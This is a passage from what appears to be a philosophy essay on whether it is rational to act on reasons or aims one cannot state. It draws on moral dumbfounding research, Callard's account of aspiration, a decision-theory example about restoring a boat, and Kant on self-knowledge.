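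2. A teacher can describe the plays' merits, but nobody could come to appreciate them as the reader does just by accepting her description, however detailed it was.
3. If words could fully express the reader's grounds, an expert teacher could express them, and a student who accepted what she said would be as well placed as the reader.
4. So the reader has grounds that neither he nor his teacher can fully state.
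5. A person can therefore have good enough reasons for valuing something without being able to state them fully.

Ebels-Duggan thinks love works the same way. People don't usually come to love someone by considering a list of merits, and we would worry about anyone who decided to marry purely because of an argument. Some philosophers conclude that love isn't based on reasons at all, so asking why you love someone is like asking why you have a headache. She replies that someone in love is convinced of another person's value, and a headache involves no such conviction. She suggests that most of the commitments people build good lives around are like this, including many people's devotion to music, sport, mathematics or religion.

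The third step is doubtful. An explanation of a joke can cover everything that makes it funny without making anyone laugh. Similarly, a perfect critic might state everything that makes the plays great, and her readers might still have to see them performed to appreciate it. So the argument doesn't quite prove that there are reasons nobody could state. It doesn't need to, because the student had good grounds as soon as he saw what was good in the plays, even if a critic later puts all of it in a book. The nurse, too, says only that she can't give her reasons, not that nobody could.

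Ebels-Duggan also argues that the demand for a full statement is excessive. In introductory ethics classes, some student always wants an argument that torture and enslavement are wrong. She thinks these students don't doubt it, but have learned that in a philosophy class they should hold only views they can defend. But a sincere sceptic can question any defence, and then question the answer. If people were entitled only to views they could defend to the end, hardly anyone would be entitled to think that torture is wrong. This is a good argument against demanding a complete defence, but it doesn't excuse someone who can't begin one, since nearly everyone can at least say that torture hurts.

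### Huckleberry Finn's bad conscience

Unlike the student, who thinks well of his love for the plays, Huckleberry Finn in Mark Twain's novel is ashamed of helping Jim escape from slavery. Huck has grown up believing that helping a slave escape is robbing the owner, so while the two are travelling down the Mississippi on a raft, he sets off in a canoe to turn Jim in. When two men hunting for runaways ask whether the man on his raft is black or white, Huck says white and lets them think there is smallpox on board. He can find no argument for what he has done and decides he is too weak to do right. Later he writes to Jim's owner, but tears up the letter and expects to go to hell for it.

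In 1974, the philosopher Jonathan Bennett wrote that Huck had principles and arguments on one side and only feelings on the other. Nomy Arpaly disagrees in *Unprincipled Virtue* (2003). She points out that Huck has spent weeks listening to Jim's hopes and fears and noticing how much they resemble his own. He never concludes that Jim is a person who deserves to be treated as one, but what he has noticed changes how he sees Jim. On Arpaly's reading, when Huck lies to the two men, he is responding to the fact that Jim is a person. That is an excellent reason to protect Jim, and Huck deserves moral credit for acting on it.

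Whether Arpaly is right depends on what would have changed Huck's behavior. Her reading fits the novel better than the idea that he was just squeamish about handing anyone over, because Jim's words about freedom, his family and their friendship make it so hard for Huck to betray him. Mere squeamishness would have made him as reluctant on the first day as after weeks of conversation, and he would have protected a murderer too.

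A motivating reason is usually defined as something the person thinks counts in favour of the act. On this definition, Huck's reason for lying can't be that Jim is a person, because Huck doesn't think that counts in favour of lying. Eslami (2024), in *Knowing One's Own Motivating Reasons*, argues that the definition is wrong to require that people be able to report their reasons. For example, we blame people for acting on racist motives even when they can't detect those motives in themselves. If people can deserve blame for a motive they couldn't report, Huck can presumably deserve credit for one.

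So someone can be moved by a good reason that he can't state and wouldn't recognise as good. But readers of the novel only know that Huck's reason is good because they can state it for him. A boy with equally strong and wordless feelings against Jim would have been just as sure and just as unable to explain. Huck can't tell his decency from weakness, so he has a good reason but no basis for relying on it. The nurse has a similar problem if nobody, including her, can say what is good about her evenings.

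### A saucer of mud

Anscombe thought we can't make sense of a person's wanting something unless we can see what they find good about it. In *Intention*, she imagines a man who says he wants a saucer of mud, but doesn't want it for anything. We would ask whether the mud was a symbol of something, whether he found it delightful, or whether he only wanted something to call his own. If he said no to everything, we would no longer understand him. Anscombe accepts "no particular reason" as an answer about many actions, but she thinks it would be unintelligible if a man hunted out every green book in his house and spread them carefully on the roof.

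The American philosopher Warren Quinn imagined a man who turns on every radio he sees, though he doesn't want to listen to anything. Quinn argued that this urge gives him no reason to turn on radios, however strong it is. Noticing that he tends to turn on radios wouldn't help the man decide what to do next.

The nurse is better off than these two, though the colleague might disagree. Anscombe requires only that a person see something good in what she wants, not that she be able to describe it. The nurse can show what she sees by running her thumb along a seam and saying "feel that". Ebels-Duggan uses both earlier examples to support her own view. She agrees that we need to know what value a person sees in an action, but she thinks that someone can see it through experience without being able to put all of it into a sentence.

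Pointing alone seems too weak a test of whether someone has a reason, since the man with the saucer could point at his mud. The nurse also rejects some seams and recuts others, and another boatbuilder could learn which ones she would reject. If the man turned down most saucers of mud and kept a few, and we could gradually learn to predict which, we would begin to suspect that he saw something in them. But if the nurse felt driven to the shed every evening and found nothing good there, she would be like the man with the radios, and even ten years of feeling driven would give her no reason to go back.

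### The demand for an account

In Plato's *Laches*, Socrates gets the general Laches to agree that people can say what they know, then asks him what courage is. Laches tries several definitions, and Socrates finds fault with each. Laches complains that he still thinks he knows what courage is but can't put it into words. In the *Gorgias*, Socrates says that cookery is only a knack, not a craft, because the cook can't explain why his methods work.

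In 1966 the British philosopher Peter Geach called it a fallacy to think that people must be able to define a word to know when it applies. We usually know examples first, and use them to test a definition. In Plato's *Laches*, the general Laches praises the courage Socrates showed when they retreated together from Delium. His later failure to define courage hardly shows that he was wrong about Socrates.

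It is still useful to be able to explain why something is right. Socrates says in the *Meno* that true opinions tend to run away until we tie them down by working out why they are true. A baker can know that a loaf is good without knowing why, but if she doesn't know why her bread rises, she won't know what to change when it stops rising. Similarly, if the nurse can't say what makes a seam right, she may not know how to make one in a different wood.

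A more serious complaint about unstated reasons is that nobody can check them. A bigot might say that experience has shown him that some people are worth less than others and, if asked for his grounds, answer that they can't be put into words. Ebels-Duggan accepts that philosophers need an account of when such an experience justifies a commitment, and that people should have at least some idea whether theirs does, but she doesn't provide that account. Until somebody does, her argument shows that the nurse's reasons could be good, but not how to distinguish them from the bigot's.

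How much this matters depends partly on whom the decision affects. In January 2016 a committee of the Scottish Parliament took less than a minute to reject a petition to legalise incest between consenting adults. McHugh, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Just wrong?*, note that the committee didn't discuss the petition's arguments, including the claim that the law was discriminatory, and that its chair reportedly called the idea "abhorrent". Even if the committee was right to reject the petition, people whose liberty a law restricts can reasonably expect a fuller explanation. Many political philosophers think that citizens owe one another reasons that any reasonable person could accept. The nurse owes her colleague much less because she isn't making a law.

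### "I just know it's wrong"

Incest is also the subject of the best-known experiments on moral dumbfounding, in which people keep to a moral judgement although they can't give a reason for it. In 2000 Jonathan Haidt, Fredrik Björklund and Scott Murphy interviewed students at the University of Virginia. One story was about a brother and sister, Julie and Mark, who sleep together once while on holiday. They use two forms of contraception, enjoy it, keep it secret, and feel closer afterwards. When students said this was wrong, an interviewer argued with them. If they mentioned inbreeding, he reminded them of the contraception, and if they mentioned emotional harm, he reminded them that there wasn't any. Many dropped one reason after another, then said that they couldn't explain it but knew it was wrong. The share of students who thought that what Julie and Mark did was acceptable rose from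 20% at the start to 32% by the end.

The students were better at defending their opinions of Heinz, a man who steals a drug to save his wife. Haidt took the results as evidence that people usually make moral judgements by quick intuition and look for reasons afterwards. If he is right, people can hold a value without being able to say why, and keep holding it after someone has rebutted every reason they offered.

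This was very little evidence for such an influential idea. McHugh (2018), in *It's wrong but I can't explain why!*, points out that the study had a final sample of only 30 people, never appeared in a peer-reviewed journal, and didn't report how many people counted as dumbfounded. Some of the 68% who still objected at the end may have had a good reason and stated it.

Royzman, Kim and Leeman (2015), in *The curious tale of Julie and Mark*, argued that most of these students probably had reasons all along. They asked 24 other students to rate how believable parts of the story were, from 0 to 100. The average rating was 83 for the claim that the pair would keep their secret, 25 for the claim that their relationship wouldn't suffer, and 20 for the claim that there would be no bad consequences for them or those close to them. People who don't believe that an act was harmless have an ordinary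 reason to object to it. They can also object that it was reckless, just as drunk driving is wrong even when the driver gets home safely. Stanley, Yin and Sinnott-Armstrong (2019), in *A reason-based explanation for moral dumbfounding*, likewise found that many people were sensitive to the likelihood of harm when they judged taboo acts.

Royzman and colleagues then interviewed 28 students, using arguments like Haidt's. Twenty-one objected to what Julie and Mark did, and at some point 15 of them chose a statement that they had no strong reason but just felt it was wrong. Yet all 21 also said they couldn't believe that nobody would suffer. The interviewers pointed out this kind of inconsistency to 17 of them, and all 17 agreed that they shouldn't have dropped their reasons. Most explained that they had felt under pressure, or had thought they were supposed to answer as if there were no harm.

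In a third study, with 53 students, the researchers found four who accepted that the act was harmless, believed that harmless acts aren't wrong, and objected anyway. In interviews, one of the four changed her mind about Julie and Mark, one changed her mind about harmless acts, and one said he had only been reporting what society thinks, which left one of the 53 students dumbfounded.

These interviews suggest that people's silence under questioning is poor evidence that they have no reason. The nurse may once have told her colleague that she liked getting a joint exactly right. If he answered that a boatyard could do it faster, she might have dropped the subject because she saw he wouldn't accept her reason. She might then have started saying she had none.

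### Accepting a reason someone offers

McHugh, McGann and colleagues, in *Reasons or Rationalisations*, reply that people may agree with a reason that had nothing to do with their judgement. In the paper's example, Pat doesn't want to go swimming because it is too much effort. His friend John adds that there is a surfing competition on, so the beach will be crowded. Pat says, "Yeah exactly!", although he had not been thinking of the competition when he decided.

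Endorsing a reason doesn't show that a person's judgement depends on it. In McHugh and colleagues' first study, 22 people ended up saying that there was nothing wrong with what Julie and Mark did, but twelve of them had also endorsed one of the reasons Royzman and colleagues had offered for thinking it wrong, either by doubting that it was harmless or by agreeing that breaking a moral norm for fun is wrong in itself. McHugh and colleagues therefore counted people as having a reason only if they had both endorsed it and mentioned it in their own words. In two further studies they also asked about boxing and contact sports, and counted expected harm as someone's reason only if she objected to those as well.

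The table shows how many people said that the act was wrong but that they couldn't think of a reason.

| | First study | Second study | Third study |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 20 of 110 (18%) | 21 of 111 (19%) | 88 of 502 (18%) |
| Leaving out people who endorsed a reason | 0 of 14 | 2 of 20 (10%) | 9 of 84 (11%) |
| Leaving out only those who also gave it in their own words | 8 of 52 (15%) | 9 of 61 (15%) | 52 of 294 (18%) |
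| As above, with the question about sports | not asked | 10 of 73 (14%) | 69 of 345 (20%) |

The figures for everyone are close to the 16% and 20% that McHugh, McGann and colleagues (2017), in *Searching for moral dumbfounding*, had found in earlier computer tasks. Even the exclusions that Royzman and colleagues used left some dumbfounded people in the two later studies. Dumbfounding therefore seems to be real but much less common than Haidt's interviews suggested. (As the lecture notes *Moral Dumbfounding* point out, Haidt had predicted more of it for harmless acts than for harmful ones, and the studies by Royzman and colleagues didn't test that.)

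The question about sports is too strict a test, because someone can worry about damage to a family without objecting to bruises in a rugby match. Only one person in the second study passed it. Requiring people to give the reason in their own words is also a problem, because it depends on the assumption that if a reason had produced someone's judgement, she could have written it down. Ebels-Duggan denies this about values in general. Some people who recognised a reason only when they read it may have been like Pat, agreeing with something that had never occurred to them. Others may have been reading a good description of what had bothered them from the start. The experiments can't distinguish these two groups, and the nurse would face the same problem if her colleague suggested "craftsmanship" and she agreed.

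### The man on the bridge

McHugh and colleagues found that dumbfounding was also common outside the West. About half of 42 Chinese students, and 89 of 181 Indians, said about at least one of four stories that something was wrong but that they couldn't think of a reason.

In one story, which involved harm rather than a harmless taboo, somebody pushes a man off a bridge to stop a runaway trolley from killing five people. Of the Indian participants, 26% said this was wrong but they couldn't think why, compared with 18% for the story of Julie and Mark. In a third group, mainly from the Middle East and North Africa, more people again said this about the bridge story than about any other.

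Many philosophers think there is a good reason not to push the man to his death, even though five others will die if he stays where he is, and they have spent decades trying to say exactly what it is. A participant who couldn't give that reason on a questionnaire may still have been responding to something important about using a person to stop a trolley. Someone who can't say what is wrong with a secret holiday affair would have ticked the same box, but may have no good reason at all.

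A 2006 study by Fiery Cushman, Liane Young and Marc Hauser shows that people can follow a principle they can't state. The researchers gave people pairs of similar stories about harmful acts. People tended to judge it worse to harm someone as a means to an end than to cause the same harm as a side effect, but most couldn't explain why they had judged the two cases differently. They were better at explaining judgements that followed the other two principles in the study. *Moral judgment as information processing*, a review of the research, reports that as few as 19% of people couldn't justify their answers for one of these. It also suggests that the best-known experiments exaggerate how often people are dumbfounded, or unable to justify their moral judgements, because the experiments rely on disgusting acts, and people find disgust harder to justify than anger.

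The people in Cushman's study weren't choosing at random, so something in the stories must have guided them, but it may not have been a good reason. Philosophers still argue about whether harming someone as a means is worse than harming them as a side effect. Similarly, consistent choices would show that the nurse's standards are real, but not that they were worth ten years.

### What the nurse can and can't say

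The nurse might be able to give part of her reason. If she says that she loves the way a good joint closes, her colleague can ask what is so good about that, and she may soon have nothing to add. This shouldn't worry her, because anyone who values anything eventually runs out of words, as Ebels-Duggan argues. She has met Anscombe's requirement, since we can see what she likes about the work. Like Laches, she can give examples even if she can't give a definition. Her colleague can still doubt that a good joint is worth ten years, but she has given him a reason.

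If the nurse can say nothing at all, her position is much weaker. Ebels-Duggan allows that a student might not yet be able to say anything about why the plays are so compelling, and Huck shows that someone can act on an excellent reason while thinking he has none. So the nurse may have a good reason. But she can't offer her silence, or the strength of her feeling, as evidence of it, because people with bad reasons or none can feel just as strongly. She should at least be able to pick out something in the shed that she finds good. If she can't, she has no more reason to go back than Quinn's man has to turn on another radio.

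Or she might explain her reason well and still not convince her colleague. We would learn very little about her reason from that, since he may never have looked closely at a boat. The students who gave up their objections to Julie and Mark's holiday also failed to convince their interviewer, and some of their objections were sensible. An objection from another boatbuilder would count for more, especially if he could say what she had overlooked.

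Convincing people matters more when she wants something from them. If she asked her husband to put their savings into fitting out the cabin, he would be entitled to a reason he could weigh against the case for a new roof. The best she could offer might be "Come and look at it." If he came, learned what to look for, and still saw nothing in it, that would be some evidence against her, though wanting a new roof might also have influenced his judgment.

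## Is it rational to pursue an end you cannot yet describe?

The nurse wants her husband to look at the boat because she thinks he could learn to see what is good about it. She may still be learning this herself, if she is trying to see what the old boatbuilder she once admired saw in his work. She can't say what she is after, and she would have less to learn if she could. Agnes Callard would call the nurse's reason proleptic, because the nurse knows she doesn't fully grasp the value she is pursuing.

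### The music student

Callard's main example is a student who takes a music appreciation class. She explains why this is puzzling in the interview *Agnes Callard on the Theory of Everything* (Conversations with Tyler, 2018). If the student already valued classical music, she wouldn't need the class, and if she doesn't value it, it is hard to see why she should take it. By the same reasoning, nobody should try to become interested in anything new. The puzzle resembles one in Plato's *Meno*, where Meno argues that inquiry is pointless because if you don't know the answer, you won't know how to start, and if you do know it, you have no need to inquire.

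Callard's solution is that the student's reason has two "faces". If someone asks why she is taking the class, she may say that classical music is one of the great goods of our civilization, but the words will sound a little hollow, and she won't be able to add much. Callard calls this the distal face of her reason, because it belongs to the person she hopes to become. The proximate face is whatever appeals to her now, which may be slightly embarrassing. She might admire some of the people in the class, or fantasize about a richer life with music in it.

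Callard compares a student who wants to learn to appreciate music with one who only wants a good grade. Katsafanas (2019), in *Review of Agnes Callard, Aspiration*, calls them Jane and Brad. Brad would be happy to get his grade without learning anything about the value of music. Jane wants a good grade too, but she would turn down any way of getting one that didn't help her appreciate music. She doesn't love music yet, so she may have to force herself to sit through a symphony, or promise herself chocolate if she listens a bit longer.

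### Why Callard thinks ordinary reasons fall short

Callard concludes that the grade and the value of music somehow combine into a single reason for Jane. If Jane gave only the grade, she would sound like Brad, and if she gave only the value of music, she would be pretending to love it more than she does. Treating them as two separate reasons would be simpler, but it would make her sound like a music lover who also wants a grade, and it would be strange for a music lover to take a music appreciation class.

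Callard argues that a desire can explain only why someone tries to satisfy it, not why she tries to strengthen it. Jane may already have a mild desire for music, but she could satisfy it by putting on a song she knows.

Callard also denies that Jane is serving some other value she already has. *Liberal Education and the Possibility of Valuational Progress* (Callard 2017) distinguishes self-cultivation, in which people become better at living by their existing values, from aspiration, in which they acquire new ones. Someone who joins a gym for her health is not aspiring, even if she hopes to come to love exercise. *Aspiration*, a review of Callard's 2018 book in The Philosophers' Magazine, gives the example of a smoker who takes a drug to reduce her craving for cigarettes. She is not aspiring either, because she is changing her desires for the sake of something else she already wants.

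If Callard is right, some standard theories of rationality are incomplete. Many philosophers think that people have reason to do only what they could arrive at by reasoning well from their current desires. *Proleptic Reasons* argues that learning to value something new isn't a way of satisfying the values one has, so Jane's reason can't be of this kind. Decision theory has a similar problem because it tells people to choose whatever they can expect to best satisfy their preferences. In Robert Hartman's review, also called *Aspiration*, the student would satisfy her current desires much better by taking another psychology course. Callard replies that if people typically break a set of rules in some part of life, we may have misunderstood which rules apply there. That is weak support by itself, since people regularly misjudge odds and this doesn't give us reason to revise the rules of probability.

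Her theory doesn't cover everyone with an unstated aim. She told Conversations with Tyler that people can't aspire to something without knowing it. By that standard, a nurse who is avoiding her home without realising it isn't aspiring to anything.

Callard also thinks that people can aspire only to what is actually good. She had expected to find that someone could aspire to be a gangster, but every version of the story she told could equally have been about ambition, which aims at things a person already wants. So the nurse can't be sure that she is aspiring. If the old man's methods turn out to be merely slow, then by Callard's definition she wasn't aspiring, although it may still have been reasonable of her to find out.

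### Could the student just be curious?

Katsafanas doubts that Jane's case calls for a new kind of reason. He used to hate running, but he liked being outside, clearing his head and having a challenge. He set out to enjoy the running itself, and eventually he did. It became less gruelling, and he noticed pleasures he had missed, such as controlling his own fatigue. He had enough reason to run at every stage, although the reasons changed. He thinks it is a mistake to explain months or years of effort by a single desire. A medical student, for example, attends lectures, reads books, gives injections and talks with patients, and she has several reasons for doing each.

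He also points out that ordinary reasons often combine without simply adding up. A skilled athlete wants to win, but against opponents who might beat him. He could make the game harder by putting rocks in his socks, or win easily by playing against children, but neither would satisfy both desires. It is not mysterious that he looks for strong opponents whom he can beat.

Running is not quite like Jane's case, because it got Katsafanas outside whether or not he came to love it. Callard could call his running self-cultivation. Katsafanas is more persuasive when he argues that Jane knows more about her goal than Callard suggests. She can say that music seems valuable to her, though she can't yet explain why, and that she would like to understand what people she respects love about it. Most people act on goals they only partly understand. For example, someone may know that he is arguing with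 a friend about who was at fault but not notice the jealousy that is making him so fierce.

Wolfson (2024), in *Eros, Interest, and Partiality*, complains that the students in Callard's examples never seem to want to do the thing they are learning to value. In his version of the music student example, something has already caught the student's interest. Perhaps she heard a piece that both baffled and intrigued her, as free improvisation did him when he first heard it. She can then say that she is new to music but finds it appealing, or that other people seem to get much more out of it than she does. These reasons are good enough for a learner. When her homework bores her, it is natural for her to remind herself why she wanted to take the class. If that doesn't work, she may conclude that music isn't for her.

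Wolfson also describes a student who feels guilty that she takes no pleasure in music. Her guilt is an ordinary reason too. He has started projects in this spirit himself, and sometimes realised partway through that he didn't care about them. He wouldn't be very troubled if she turned out to be acting irrationally.

These objections make it doubtful that we need proleptic reasons. If Jane has some feeling for music, that feeling and her curiosity can explain why she persists, and if she has none, it is less clear that she should. People can want something under a very vague description, as a child wants whatever is inside a wrapped present, and Jane can want whatever her teacher hears in a string quartet. Callard is right that Jane doesn't simply follow her present taste, since Jane suspects that she is at fault when a symphony bores her, but a curious person can suspect that too. Callard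 and her critics agree that a person with a partial grasp of a value can reasonably pursue it before she can describe it, and this is the point that matters most for the nurse.

Other people often give her grounds for thinking there is more to find. In a passage quoted in DemystifySci's *Become Your Future Self*, Callard calls aspirants "characteristically needy people", because they can see that their own ideas of what is valuable are inadequate. Wolfson thinks Callard exaggerates this, and mentions Paul Pena, a blind blues musician who taught himself Tuvan throat singing. But even Pena had heard Tuvan singers. The nurse has the old boatbuilder, and she would have less reason to trust her inkling if nobody else had ever found that kind of work valuable.

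An inkling can still be an illusion. Callard distinguishes trying to like something from pretending to like it, but Thomason (2019), in *Review of Agnes Callard's "Aspiration"*, thinks people can't always tell which they are doing. Someone trying to like yoga may not know whether she feels relaxed or is only telling herself so, particularly if she thinks she is supposed to like it.

Thomason also wonders how many changes of value are as deliberate as Jane's. A person might start getting up early because she has no other time to exercise, and find much later that she has become a morning person. The nurse could have come to love boatbuilding the same way, without setting out to.

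### Knowing the direction

Nate Soares, an American researcher who wrote a series of essays on motivation around 2015, thinks nearly everyone is pursuing something they can't describe. In "You don't get to know what you're fighting for", he says he can easily name things he is against, such as Alzheimer's disease and human extinction, but finds it much harder to say what he is for.

Soares thinks that people who give a short answer about what they care about are usually leaving something out. Someone might say that all she cares about is satisfying as many preferences as possible. Soares imagines an old friend who eats a sandwich that changes him, so that all he wants is to stare at a white wall undisturbed. By her principle, she should help him find a wall. Soares would press a button to change him back, out of loyalty to the person he used to be. If she would press it too, she cares about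 something that her principle doesn't mention.

Soares thinks there are facts about what each person cares about, and that people can be wrong about them, though he doesn't believe in a morality that exists apart from people. Introspection doesn't yet reveal all of these facts. Since human values came from a long evolutionary history full of accidents, he would be surprised if a short description could cover them. He also thinks people have a strong incentive to believe that they care about simple things, so he is suspicious of anyone who claims to know exactly what they are fighting for.

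He doesn't think this should stop anyone from acting. "I can sure see which direction the arrow points," he writes. People have a lot of evidence about their values, and they can use it to decide what to do next without an exact description of where they are heading.

Chater's work suggests that there may not always be a fact of the kind Soares describes. Even if there is, his argument about evolution mainly shows that nobody can sum up everything they value in a sentence, which leaves open whether a person can say what one boat is for. If the nurse is avoiding an argument at home, a short sentence would be enough to state her purpose.

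A direction is enough when it leads toward every end a person might have. In Soares's example, almost anything he might turn out to want for humanity requires that there still be people. Similarly, nearly any use the nurse might have for the boat requires a sound hull, but the direction will stop helping her when she gets to the cabin. And if she mainly wants to be out of the house, a better hull doesn't bring her any closer to that.

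It also matters whether the nurse can undo her choice. Wolfson points out that a student who doesn't like her music class can drop it, whereas someone who finds that parenthood doesn't suit her is still a parent. The nurse can take off a badly fitted plank, but she should want to know more about her goal before she borrows against the house to buy an engine.

### Asking what one is trying to achieve

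Anna Salamon, who later helped found the Center for Applied Rationality, thinks people should ask themselves about their goals much more often than they do. *Humans are not automatically strategic* (Salamon, 2010) takes up another writer's example of a man who wants to be the best comedian ever and decides to improve by watching reruns of the cartoon *Garfield and Friends*. People like him have goals in a limited sense. They tell others their aims, look for activities that seem to fit, and may feel glad or disappointed about the results. But he hasn't asked what a good comedian looks like, or how he could tell whether he was becoming one.

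An eight-year-old fails a calculus test because most possible answers are wrong and nothing guides him to the right ones. Salamon sees no need to suppose that he is afraid of success. Most ways of pursuing a goal are also ineffective, and neither evolution nor culture has taught people to find the few that work. She notes that people go through long training programmes "to make money" without spending a few hours comparing salaries, and spend their Saturdays "enjoying themselves" without keeping track of what they enjoy.

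She recommends that people ask what they are trying to achieve and how they could tell if they had achieved it. Then they should gather information, test different methods, and put most of their effort into the ones that work best. They should also make sure that the goal is really theirs, and that fear or doubt about whether it is worth the effort isn't holding them back.

Some commenters on Salamon's post objected that this would take too long. One argued that a quick guess is often good enough. Another said that people sensibly leave much of their reasoning to others, and that he would trust a friend who had done twenty bungee jumps over an argument about how the equipment works. Someone replied that common advice is slow to catch up with changes in, for example, which jobs pay well. The objection about time is weak in the nurse's case. At six hours a week for fifty weeks a year, she would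 have spent 3,000 hours on the boat in ten years, and she could easily have used a few of them to think about why.

Another commenter had tried for years to bring his feelings into line with his reasoning, but came to believe that his feelings were often a better guide to what would satisfy him. If the same is true of the nurse, the fact that she keeps going back to the shed is some evidence that the work suits her, even if she can't defend it.

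Salamon's advice works best for people who can already name their goal. Watching cartoons is a silly plan for someone who wants to be a comedian, but a good one for someone who wants a pleasant evening and likes to think of himself as a comedian. *Humans are not automatically strategic inner work edition*, a 2026 follow-up, mentions people who say they want to get fit but do only what is fun and sociable. They may be bad at getting fit, or they may have another goal that they haven't mentioned and are pursuing well.

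The nurse may have come up with "for the exercise" only because her colleague pressed her. She would need to check that goal, as Salamon recommends, before following the rest of the advice.

Salamon and Soares disagree less than they seem to, because Soares's advice allows people to keep looking for their ends and Salamon's allows them to act before they have found them. The nurse still has to decide what to do in the meantime and how much effort to put into the search.

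### Three accounts of one boat

Suppose the hull is finished and the nurse has to decide what to do about the cabin. She thinks there is a 0.5 probability that the boat is for sailing, 0.3 that it is for good workmanship, and 0.2 that it is for spending time with her niece. She could pay a boatyard to fit the cabin and launch in May. She could build the cabin alone to the highest standard, which would take years. Or she could build a plainer one with her niece, taking care over the joints, and launch the summer after next.

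The table shows how good each choice would be, out of 10, on each account of what the boat is for. To get a choice's expected score, she multiplies its score on each account by the probability of that account and adds the results.

| | Sailing (0.5) | Workmanship (0.3) | Her niece (0.2) | Expected score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pay the boatyard | 10 | 0 | 0 | 5 |
| Build alone | 0 | 10 | 0 | 3 |
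| Build with her niece | 7 | 7 | 7 | 7 |

She should build the cabin with her niece, even though that account of the boat is the least likely of the three. If she acted on her best guess, she would pay the boatyard and have an even chance of scoring nothing. Decision theory lets her choose well without being certain of her end, as long as she can say how likely each account is and how good each choice would be if that account were true.

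### What finding out would be worth

She would do better still if she could find out what the boat was for before she chose. If it was for sailing, she would pay the boatyard and score 10. If it was for workmanship, she would build alone and score 10. If it was for her niece, she would score 7. Before she finds out, her expected score is:

0.5 × 10 + 0.3 × 10 + 0.2 × 7 = 9.4

Without finding out, the best she can expect is 7, so finding out is worth 2.4. It would be worth spending up to that amount in time, money or trouble on it.

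Learning part of the answer may be worth much less. If she could find out only whether the boat was for sailing, her expected score would rise to 8.5, a gain of 1.5. Finding out only whether it was for her niece would be worth nothing, because she would build with her niece either way. Even if the boat wasn't for her niece, the probability of sailing would rise only to 0.625, and paying the boatyard would have an expected score of 6.25, still less than 7. So before she spends weeks searching for her purpose, she should ask whether the answer would change what she does.

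She might also get the answer wrong. Suppose that when she asks herself what the boat is for, she has a 60% chance of giving the true account and a 20% chance of giving each of the others. If she believes whatever answer she comes up with, her expected score is 6.76, which is worse than if she had never asked. If she treats the answer only as evidence, she will change her plan only when the answer is sailing, because that answer makes the sailing account 75% likely. Her expected score is then 7.2, so asking is worth 0.2, a small fraction of what a reliable answer would be worth.

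### When the sums break down

All of this assumes there is a fact for her to find. If she hasn't yet decided what the boat is for, 0.5 can't be the probability that it is for sailing, and searching won't give her the missing 2.4. She might still choose to build with her niece because that keeps several possibilities open, but she would eventually have to decide.

The example also assumes that only one account is true. She may care about all three things, with sailing making up half of what she wants from the boat, workmanship three tenths and her niece a fifth. The scores are the same, and building with her niece still gets 7. But trying to find out what she wants is now worth nothing, because she already knows her ends and how much each matters.

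The scores also have to be comparable. In the table, a perfect 10 for sailing counts exactly as much as a perfect 10 for workmanship. But far more may be at stake in the choice if the boat is for sailing than if it is for anything else. If we triple the sailing scores, paying the boatyard has an expected score of 15 and building with her niece has one of 14, so she should pay the boatyard. Whether to triple them depends on how a good summer at sea compares with a well-made locker. She can't work that out from the probabilities, and she may have no idea how else to judge it.

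The sums are least helpful in the kind of case that interests Callard. If the nurse is trying to see what the old boatbuilder saw, she can add a column for it, but she would have to guess at the scores because she doesn't yet know what would count as doing well. Working on the boat may also change what she values. And if she has never noticed that she is avoiding her husband, she won't include that in the table.

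Even if every number is right, she was lucky to have an option that did fairly well on all three accounts. If building with her niece scored only 4 on each, her best choice would be to pay the boatyard, with an expected score of 5 and an even chance of getting nothing she wanted. Finding out first would then raise her expected score by 3.8, to 8.8, instead of by 2.4. She would also have no compromise option if someone offered her a good price for the boat, because she can't sell half of it. Before she answered, it would be worth borrowing a friend's boat for a weekend to see whether she still liked sailing.

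## When should an unstated aim be distrusted, and how can it be checked?

A weekend on a friend's boat might show the nurse whether she still likes sailing, but not whether she has been going to the shed to avoid her husband. People often suspect that unstated motives are worse than stated ones, and the philosopher Immanuel Kant thought that nobody could ever rule this out in their own case.

### The dear self

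In *Groundwork for the Metaphysics of Morals* (1785), Kant argues that people who have made a great sacrifice can't be certain why they did it. Even if they examine themselves as sharply as they can and find no motive but duty that could have been strong enough, a secret impulse of self-love may have been the real cause. He writes that we like to credit ourselves with noble motives, and that "we can never fully get behind the covert incentives". When he looks closely at what people do, he keeps finding self-interest, which he calls "the dear self".

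This troubled Kant because he thought that an action has moral worth only if the person does it from duty. The nurse has no duty to restore a boat, but the reasoning applies to her too. If she looks for a discreditable motive and finds none, that should reassure her only if she would have found one had it been there.

The nurse might look at her conduct instead of her feelings. Ware (2009), in *The Duty of Self-Knowledge*, explains that Kant tentatively suggested this, but that it doesn't remove the problem, because people flatter themselves about their conduct too. The nurse could count the dinners she has missed and attribute them all to good drying weather. Ware also notes that Kant thought people overlook their selfish motives but left no room for someone overlooking a good one. Huckleberry Finn is a counterexample if Arpaly is right about him.

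Some scholars think Kant was less sceptical than this. *Kant on moral self opacity* argues that Kant thought people who act from duty are conscious of the moral law moving them, which would make no sense if they could never know why they act. On this reading, Kant thought self-deception was everywhere but did not think it was inescapable, which is close to Hubacher Haerle's view that motives are hard but not impossible to know.

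In 1797 Kant made knowing your own heart the first of all duties to yourself. MacKenzie (2025), in *A Funny Thing Happened on the Way to Self-Knowledge*, argues that the attempt can be worth making even if it fails. For example, a teacher finishes grading, notices that the top five marks all went to white male students, and asks herself whether she was biased. She never finds out, but in asking she takes her own conduct seriously and accepts that a flattering answer isn't true just because she would like it to be. MacKenzie thinks people need to see themselves as flawed but capable of doing right if they are to hold themselves to moral standards. Someone who is sure she couldn't be biased doesn't see herself this way, and neither does someone who decides from one bad result that she is hopeless.

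This is a good defence of the teacher's effort, although her students would gain more if she covered the names on the next set of essays. MacKenzie shows that self-scrutiny can improve a person even if she learns nothing about her motives, but it doesn't follow that she should rely on it when she has a better way to learn about them.

### Motives that it pays to hide

In *The Elephant in the Brain* (2018), Kevin Simler, a software engineer and writer, and Robin Hanson, an economist, argue that people hide motives from themselves because a motive is easier to conceal from others if you don't know you have it. Human groups enforce rules, they point out, and many of the rules concern motives. For example, we forgive someone who hits us by accident but not someone who does it on purpose. People therefore watch each other for bad motives. In an interview with Wiblin and Harris (2018), *Why we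 have to lie to ourselves*, Hanson compares the conscious mind to a press secretary, who has to give acceptable explanations for decisions that others make.

Some evidence suggests that deceiving yourself helps you deceive others. In *Self-Deceived Individuals Are Better at Deceiving Others*, Lamba and Nityananda (2014) found that observers overrated overconfident people and underrated underconfident ones. But a person who overestimates her ability isn't hiding a motive, so this supports only part of the theory.

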